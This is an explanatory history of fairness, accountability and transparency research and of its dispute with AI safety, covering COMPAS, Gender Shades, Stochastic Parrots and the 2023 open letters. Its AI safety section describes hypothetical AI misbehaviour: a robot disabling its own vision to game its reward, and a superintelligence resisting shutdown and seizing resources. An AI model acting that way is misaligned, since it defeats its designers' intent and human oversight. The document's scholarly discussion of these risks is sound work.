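# Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, and the Dispute between AI Ethics and AI Safety

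## Fairness, accountability and transparency as a research programme, 2014 to 2020

AI ethics is research on the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI safety is research on keeping highly capable AI systems under control and preventing their catastrophic misuse. Since about 2022, people in the two fields have argued publicly over which harms deserve attention first. Much of AI ethics, as an organised field, grew out of a one-day workshop in Montreal.

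### The first workshop and its three words

Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the workshop on 12 December 2014 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their rules from past data. Their call, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), cited "growing anxieties" about decisions in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. It linked these anxieties to a 90-day review of big data that President Obama had ordered at the start of the year. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it, and that people could not examine the algorithms used to judge them. It recommended that the government acquire more technical expertise to stop discrimination.

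The organisers then used the call to ask computer scientists whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could stay accurate once its designers removed discriminatory bias. They also asked which formal properties would make a classifier fair, and whether it would still work when the public knew which signals it relied on. They treated these issues partly as a constraint on machine learning and partly as problems open to "novel computational solutions". The second framing attracted a great many computer scientists and later drew most of the criticism.

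The data scientist Cathy O'Neil had announced on her blog, mathbabe, that she would be on the closing panel (*FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest*, 2014). A New York police officer had killed Garner, a Black man, that summer. In her report on the workshop, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she was glad that it had happened at all. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else who was thinking about them.

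The workshop became a series, FAT/ML, and "fairness, accountability and transparency" became the name of a field. Broadly, a fair system is free of biases that lead to discriminatory outcomes, an accountable one is answerable to the people subject to it, and a transparent one is open about how and why it reaches a decision. This summary comes from *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire of the framework.

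Researchers mostly worked with narrower meanings. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted 224 papers from the conference that succeeded the workshops. Most of the work on fairness compared outcomes between social groups, and few papers examined whether a procedure was fair. Work on accountability centred on self-governance, with technical tools for audits (structured checks of how a system treats people) and standards for industry to adopt. The most common subject in work on transparency was explainability, the attempt to give reasons for a model's output.

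*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, by Diakopoulos, Friedler and eleven other members of the community, also turned fairness, accountability and transparency into instructions for developers. It starts from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible, so "the algorithm did it" is no excuse, and lists five principles of equal weight.

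| Principle | What it requires | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A visible route to redress, and a named person inside the organisation who must put things right | Who answers for harm to users, and who has the power to change the system? |
| Explainability | An account of decisions and data in non-technical terms | How much of the system and its data can you explain or disclose? |
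| Accuracy | A record of the sources of error and uncertainty | Where do errors come from, and what is the realistic worst case? |
| Auditability | Enough access for third parties to probe and criticise the system | Can the public audit it, or does sensitive data call for a designated auditor? |
| Fairness | No discriminatory or unjust impact across demographic groups | Which groups might gain or lose, and what do errors do to each? |

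Transparency has no separate row. Explainability covers it for the people whom a system judges, and auditability covers it for outsiders with the skill to test the system. Developers were to answer the questions in a public statement and revisit their answers during design, before launch and after launch. The document provides for no regulator or penalty, so compliance is voluntary.

One of the steps under fairness is to calculate false positives and false negatives separately for each subgroup. A 2016 dispute over a courtroom risk score had shown how important this calculation could be.

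### COMPAS and the impossibility results

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts and corrections departments. Northpointe derived the scores from the answers to 137 questions, none about race, and gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Its *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, reported that the software's errors disadvantaged black defendants in two ways. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants as low risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants.

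Northpointe, later renamed equivant, said in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of bias, arguing that a high score predicted reoffending equally well for both races. In a separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics and data analysis.

Yet ProPublica's own figures agreed with the vendor's central point. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 people. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended. In its reply to the company, ProPublica called that rate the same for both groups and stood by its finding about the errors. The two sides were dividing by different totals. Northpointe calculated the share of flagged people who reoffended,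 while ProPublica calculated the share of people who did not reoffend but had been flagged.

Could a better tool have satisfied both? Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. Suppose also that a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and that 75% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, so it works equally well on both groups by two natural measures.

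| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Mistaken flags as a share of non-reoffenders | 20% | 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, though nobody has treated the groups differently. If 75% of flags are correct in both groups, there is one mistaken flag for every three correct ones. If the tool also catches 60% of reoffenders in each group, the numbers of correct and mistaken flags are both proportional to the number of reoffenders. Group B has fewer reoffenders, so it has fewer mistaken flags, spread over more people who would not reoffend.

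Closing the gap would break one of the other equalities. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% would mean flagging 160 of its harmless members, and only 43% of the group's flags would then be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping 75% of its flags correct would mean flagging only 75 of its 500 reoffenders.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one line:

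FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the formula, p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 20%, for group A and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 5%, for group B. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so the two groups could not match on all three measures.

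That is a weaker claim than saying the whole imbalance was inevitable. With those base rates and everything else equal, the formula gives a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The ratio in ProPublica's data was 1.9. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%), which widened the gap, while its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants narrowed it. Still, Chouldechova notes that a score with equal predictive value will generally have both a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate in the group that reoffends more.

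A month earlier Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had independently proved a more general result, about probability scores and not only about yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% belong to the positive class (here, the people who reoffend).
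- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y that of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If x is below 1, dividing gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. If x = 1, then y = 0, and every score is certain and correct.

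Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The same limit applies to any method of producing scores, including a panel of judges estimating risks by hand.

Neither paper settles which condition should give way, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. Chouldechova, who called fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, looked at what a court does with the score. If a high rating brings a harsher penalty, the gap in false positive rates becomes a gap in punishment among people who would not have reoffended. Where the choice is between some jail and none, black defendants in this group would be roughly twice as likely as white ones to be jailed. The calculation no longer applies if a high rating brings drug treatment or counselling instead.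 Moving the argument from the score to what courts do with it seems the most useful result of the dispute. Chouldechova did not want courts to give up on such tools, because a large literature finds them more accurate than professional judgement.

Another problem remains whichever fairness condition is chosen, because the base rates in these data count new arrests and charges, not crimes. ProPublica quoted a 2013 study of another risk score by Canadian researchers, who suspected that bias within the justice system "may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the 51% and the 39% are partly a product of the bias under investigation.

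### From workshop to conference

By 2018 the workshops had expanded beyond machine learning. The first FAT* conference met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In a press release, FAccT (2018) expected more than 450 people for 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. The asterisk, a programmer's wildcard pronounced "star", stood for a wider range than the ML in FAT/ML, as Benthall explained in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_. One of the two best-paper awards went to a technical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and the other to a case study of risk prediction in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Google and Facebook Research were among the funders.

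The conference also published *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the field's best-known audits, which tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. About 80% and 86% of the people in two existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the audit counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table gives the share of faces that each program got wrong in April and May 2017.

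| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the top row would have thought all three programs adequate. Image quality might have explained the differences between groups, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were of good and even quality and covered a wide range of skin types. On these portraits, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This makes image quality an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors, because skin colour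 may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. The vendors had not described those data.

*Gender Shades* is a simpler moral case than COMPAS. Nobody can foresee with certainty who will commit a crime, so a risk score always involves the trade-off that Kleinberg and colleagues described. But programs could already label portraits almost perfectly for some groups, and a company could narrow the gap between groups by improving its product for the rest, without sacrificing one kind of fairness for another. Buolamwini and Gebru accordingly defined transparency as publishing the demographic make-up of training and test data, and accountability as reporting performance by subgroup and working to close the gaps. They said both ideas should also extend to consent and redress, which their study did not cover.

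The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, in 2019, and was renamed ACM FAccT a year later. According to FAccT's FAQ, the name change was meant "to support greater inclusion" and followed a year-long process with community input. The FAQ places the change after the 2020 conference, but the by-laws of FAccT (2020) date it to 25 January 2020, two days before that conference opened in Barcelona.

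### Criticism from within

The Barcelona meeting made room for people who doubted the programme's premises. _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_, written by a member of the committee for the new social sciences and humanities track, presented the track as a response to critical scholarship, arguing that fairness needs more than "a computational tweak". The organisers also added a series of sessions called CRAFT to critique and rethink the terms fairness, accountability and transparency. In *CRAFT*, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch endorsed the sessions and took what researchers call a sociotechnical view, that automated decisions are processes embedded in society, with its existing imbalances of power, and not just technological tools.

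Keyes, Hutson and Durbin had already made the point satirically in *A Mulching Proposal*, which is written as a serious case study of an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. An algorithm searches social media for people over 60 with few friends, and drones collect them. The authors pose as consultants and improve the system one principle at a time.

For fairness, the engineers find that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but no more than 3.4% of any group of transgender or non-binary people. They gather more data and repair the algorithm, which then selects between 41% and 57% of every group. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. If they win, they get a replacement pensioner at a discount. For transparency, the drone reads out the variables behind the decision, including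 the number of birthday cards received. The system now meets all three criteria and kills far more people than before.

Near the end, Keyes and colleagues briefly drop the satire. They complain that the framework treats every moral failure as a fault of implementation that better data or design can fix, and that researchers who help a company pass such checks lend it legitimacy. This is a weak argument against the checks themselves, since a test can be worth running even if other tests are needed too. But they do point to a real gap. None of the five FAT/ML principles covers whether anyone should build the system in the first place, and a developer could answer every question in the social impact statement without raising the matter.

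Laufer and colleagues, most of them regular participants in the conference, supplied figures for 2018 to 2021 that help show how far the field's output deserved the satire. Fairness featured in 69% of the papers, and accountability and transparency in 26% each. Long-term impact featured in 17%, with trust and disinformation the most common subject in that category. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 17.3% used the COMPAS data, and only 23 papers in the whole collection used original empirical data. The proceedings contained little on regulation or how to enforce compliance. But accountability's share of the papers grew every year, as did that of work from law, ethics and the social sciences.

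Laufer and colleagues also wrote to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 (6.5%) replied. Because the respondents were few and self-selected, their answers are better evidence of which complaints existed than of how common they were. Respondents credited the conference with exposing them to other disciplines (an average of 3.95 out of 5) but gave a lower rating to the effect of the mix of disciplines on peer review (3.11). Some objected to the influence of industry, and one described companies' adoption of technical fixes as "empty and detrimental solutionism". None of the 54 who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian.

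The survey also asked which values the field should take up beyond its original three. Thirty-six people answered, and some wanted more attention to capitalism and the distribution of power, or to indigenous and other non-Western values. Laufer and colleagues grouped the specific suggestions under nineteen headings, including agency, safety and truth.

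## How AI safety asked different questions, and the first contacts, 2015 to 2022

When respondents to the FAccT survey suggested safety as a further value, another field had been called AI safety for years. It began with worries about machines that did not exist yet. Baum (2016) traces the field to a 1966 paper by Irving Good, who wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

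The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, summarizes its two central theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. In the standard example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity in the process.

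Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that such an intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, replies that this confuses facts with values, since a machine need not share the values that lead people to judge the killing wrong. He grants that the theses are not proved like mathematical theorems.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

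Many AI researchers thought all this was premature. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) offered them problems they could study on existing systems. The six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote that people could discuss accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems, without invoking superintelligence, and that such extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices.

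- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to finish.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, though people can check its choices only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
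- Distributional shift: the robot learned its job in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Designers can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else it might break. Penalising every change to the surroundings would give the robot an incentive to stop people from changing anything. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but they would need to define doing nothing, and a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. Amodei and colleagues left the problem open.

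*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses strong support for work on fairness, privacy and security. Its list of related problems includes how to keep machine learning systems from discriminating and how to understand what complicated systems are doing. The paper calls research on these problems urgent and promising and describes a fruitful overlap with its own topics as likely, but it gives each problem only a line.

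The two fields arguably overlapped more than that. If a face-analysis program fails on darker-skinned women because its training data contained few of them, a possibility *Gender Shades* raised, that is distributional shift. The fields were further apart on systems that only make recommendations to people. Amodei and colleagues thought such systems typically have limited potential for harm, but fairness researchers were concerned about COMPAS, which only gave courts a score.

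### The two fields side by side

The table compares the fields as they stood between about 2016 and 2022. It describes tendencies, and many researchers fit neither column neatly.

| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Discrimination, loss of privacy, decisions nobody answers for | Accidents with capable systems, up to loss of human control and extinction |
| Diagnosis of failure | Biased data, and unjust institutions whose habits a system repeats | An objective that misses what the designers wanted, or a learning process that goes wrong |
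| Evidence accepted | Audits and records of harm that has already happened | Arguments about future systems, and experiments on present ones as small-scale models |
| Remedies | Testing by subgroup, documentation, redress, regulation, sometimes not building the system | Better objectives, better oversight, and methods for aligning systems with human values |
| Funding and homes | FAccT, the AI Now Institute at New York University and ethics teams in technology companies, with some company sponsorship | The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and companies such as OpenAI, with support from philanthropists such as Open Philanthropy |

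Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, suggest that the central tension may be between working on problems that could be extreme and on those that are certain and well understood. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask whether the failures of today's systems are small-scale versions of what more advanced systems will do, or whether that is an unwarranted extrapolation. Nearly all the evidence about whether AI could cause extinction, such as a misbehaving video-game agent, depends on that extrapolation.

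Suppose an employer trains a program on old personnel files to predict which job applicants its managers would rate highly after a year. The program ranks 1,000 applicants and the employer hires the top 50.

A researcher in AI ethics would compare how often the program turns down capable people from each group. She would also distrust the ratings, since prejudiced managers produce prejudiced ratings, much as biased policing distorts the arrest figures behind a risk score. Following the FAT/ML principles, she would ask whether a rejected applicant can find out why and appeal, and who has the power to correct a mistake. She might also ask whether a program should be ranking people for this job at all.

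An AI safety researcher would start with the objective. The employer wants good workers, but the program optimises for good ratings, which it could raise by choosing people who never contradict the boss. The program might also fail without warning once the job changes and the old files no longer describe it. And because the employer sees only how its 50 hires perform, it can't discover which of the other 950 applicants it wrongly rejected unless it hires some people the program ranked low. This exploration problem matters just as much for fairness, because members of a group that the program wrongly ranks low never get the chance to show they can do the job.

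Both researchers would need to see how the program works internally, because otherwise neither could easily tell whether it relies on postcodes as a stand-in for race or on phrases that applicants have learned to put in their CVs. Both would also worry about a recruiter who has thirty seconds to approve each ranking. The ethics researcher would worry that nobody is really answerable for the decision, while the safety researcher would worry that the last check on the program has stopped working and that people may supervise far more powerful systems in the same way. They could agree on nearly every fix to this program and still disagree about whether it was worth their time.

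### Attempts at reconciliation

The dispute over priorities was public by 2016, when Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The New York Times* that superintelligence was a distraction from AI's real problems. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) answered that some measures would help with both near-term and long-term threats. For example, technical research on side effects could help keep a military drone from killing civilians now and a superintelligent stock trader from attacking people later. Baum proposed distinguishing instead between people who develop AI for intellectual reasons and people who develop it for society's benefit.

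Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side could benefit from the other's work. Policies and collaborations set up to address privacy or bias could shape how societies later handle much more capable systems. Researchers on present harms could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels themselves did some of the damage. "Near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate matters:

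- Capabilities: does the research concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects or at effects far in the future?
- Certainty: are the problems well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does it cover harms of every size or give priority to the largest?

Each is a matter of degree, and combining them reveals work that the two labels obscure. For instance, today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research in that area because they thought others had neglected it.

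Prunkl and Whittlestone also give a case where the labels misled someone. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on superhuman AI coming soon, as Dafoe and Russell replied. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and feasible today.

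Stix and Maas wanted cooperation even where such disagreements persisted. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical measure and leave aside their reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. Such agreements suit cases where a dispute looks intractable and action is urgent, and they proposed using them in four areas: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from systems that manipulate what people see and believe.

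They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public feud between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left a caricature of the field. They contrasted it with the scientists who agreed on concrete goals for missile defence and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement without shared reasons can break down when circumstances change, and that it can cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. The worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which conceals the differences and commits nobody to anything. Several of those proposing cooperation also worked at institutions concerned with catastrophic or existential risk: Baum at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Prunkl at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Maas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers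 who thought such risks imaginary had less reason to want an agreement.

Some people in AI safety did not want one either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, wrote on social media that he expected "ethical" discussion to be a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical work that decides whether things turn out well. He added that the ethics of building bridges is to not have the bridge fall down. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, had reproduced the remark by August 2019. One commenter pointed out that he was talking about the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities, not the narrower systems that FAccT studied. On that reading he was not attacking fairness research, though according to the post, people's habit of confusing alignment with "AI ethics" had probably diverted attention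 from alignment.

### Stochastic Parrots and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, presented at FAccT in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models (programs trained to predict text) could be too big. The largest had grown from 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to about 1.6 trillion in roughly two years.

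The paper's first objection is the environmental harm of training large models. Training one model while automatically searching for its best design emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That was an extreme case; a single training run of the widely used model BERT needed about as much energy as a flight across America. But the moral argument does not depend on the exact figure. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

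Their second objection is that more training text does not mean a fairer sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered the data for its model GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters could make the sample even less fair. One large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, and so probably lost many pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Nobody can check for such losses in a collection too large to document, so Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as the budget allows people to document.

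The third objection gave the paper its title. They argued that a model learns from the form of language without access to its meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with human writers. Fluent text can therefore mislead people, and high scores on tests of understanding can draw researchers away from better approaches. This part of the argument has held up least well. The computer scientist Aaronson (2022), in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, observed that newer models often correctly answered the commonsense questions that earlier ones had got wrong, so it was risky to base an argument on such failures. The objections about cost and data still hold whether or not the models understand anything.

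In one passage, Bender and colleagues came close to the concerns of AI safety. They warned of "value-lock", in which systems trained on old text preserve attitudes that social movements have since changed. In the same year, Stix and Maas listed "value lock-in" among long-term worries, meaning the risk that one generation could use technology to make its values permanent.

Gebru lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team over the paper before it appeared. Tom Simonite reported in *Wired* that in late November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to retract it. Gebru replied with conditions. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out.

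Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had said she would leave unless the company met her conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation. He said the paper had reached internal reviewers only a day before its submission and ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

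Gebru said she had not resigned. In a tweet that Information Age reprinted, she wrote that she had asked for "simple conditions" and would respond after her holiday. She told Fortune (2020) that she was dismissed over a message to a staff mailing list in which she accused Google of paying lip service to diversity. Dean gave a different reason in his email.

Kacholia's email to Gebru, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, supports part of each account. Kacholia treated the departure as something Gebru had offered, but said that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because of her message to colleagues. Google therefore chose the date, whatever Gebru had offered. It is harder to believe that Google blocked the paper only because of missing references. The draft cited 128 works, including some on smaller models and on measuring bias, and the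 Google researcher Nicolas Le Roux said that reviewers had always checked his own submissions only for sensitive material. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Gebru's dispute was with her employer, not with AI safety, but it showed how vulnerable AI ethics was to employers. Many of its leading experts worked for large technology companies because, as MIT Technology Review put it, that was where the money was. Bender feared a chilling effect on their research. The companies building large language models also employed people to work on AI safety, which made it easier to see AI safety as part of their business.

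### November 2022

Aaronson was one of those people, spending a year at OpenAI on leave from the University of Texas at Austin. The university's effective altruists hosted his lecture on 14 November 2022 (Häggström, 2022). Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had become a major source of support for AI safety. Days before the lecture, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose money the movement had been counting on, lost his fortune in a financial scandal. Later that month, Gebru argued in a *Wired* essay that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety.

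Aaronson told his audience that AI ethics and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, were "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. He said he was radically oversimplifying, and he had worked on the subject for only five months, so his remark is better evidence of the fields' reputation than of how most of their members felt. He attributed some of the hostility to politics, saying that ethics researchers were almost all on the left while alignment researchers were often centrists or libertarians.

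He wanted a single field for every worry about AI, from biased text to extinction. For years he had avoided alignment because it had neither experiments nor a rigorous mathematical theory to show researchers when they were wrong. Models such as GPT-3 had changed his mind because researchers could now test whether a safeguard worked on a working system.

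## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after Aaronson's lecture, and the quarrel among specialists soon became a public one. In the spring of 2023 researchers published three rival statements about what people should fear from AI.

### Three statements in three months

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, but also whether they should let machines spread propaganda and take over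 every job. It also called for outside audits, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm. It cited "Stochastic Parrots" as part of its evidence.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* objected nine days later. It was published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also called the institute behind the letter "longtermist". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority of our time, and they associated it with dreams of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people.

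The four argued that harm comes from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The two sides were closer on who was to blame than their tone suggests, since the institute had also accused the laboratories of an "out-of-control race".

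On 30 May, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the next statement, a single sentence. In it, more than 350 researchers, executives and others declared that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the kind of priority it gives to pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike the pause letter, it contained no specific demands of the companies whose heads had signed it. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference" and suspected it was an attempt to slow or misdirect the European Union's coming AI Act.

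The FAccT community responded with its own statement in June, during its annual conference in Chicago. The signatories wrote that in their research they had long anticipated harms such as inaccurate algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and that policymakers should use existing tools. VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatures at the time, and the list later passed 250.

Gebru and Joy Buolamwini signed, and so did Alexandra Chouldechova, as a member of the conference's executive committee. But FAccT's list also includes David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who work on AI safety, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligent machine. They could sign because the text covers AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability" and mentions neither extinction nor a pause. This is close to what Stix and Maas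 had proposed, an agreement between people who have different reasons for it, though readers can't tell from a signature which harm a person would put first.

Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, also signed. She then cited a working group she belonged to, which held that both present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention.

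### The argument, premise by premise

Most critics of the first two statements made some version of the distraction argument. It has three premises:

- Scarcity: there is only so much attention, money and political will for dealing with harms from AI.
- Displacement: talk of existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects, uses up some of what would otherwise go to present harms.
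- Priority: present harms deserve it more, because existential risk is imaginary or because present harms are certain and people know how to reduce them.

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, stated the priority premise most vividly when she called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström accepts that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but that some displacement might be justified if she is wrong. He complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain where the arguments for it fail.

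Häggström also questions whether attention to AI safety displaces attention to AI ethics. Both belong to a larger subject, the consequences of AI for society, and interest in one may increase interest in the whole subject. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about harms from AI, 70 on present harms and 30 on extinction. If alarm about extinction raises the total to 200, half on each, the share for present harms falls from 70% to 50%, but the number of articles about them rises from 70 to 100. Whether critics should care about the share or the amount depends on the resource in question.

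Public attention can grow in this way, at least for a while. It is harder to judge whether research money can. Buolamwini argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". That is plausible where one funder or university department chooses between the two fields. But a donor who cares only about extinction would not have funded an audit of a hiring program anyway.

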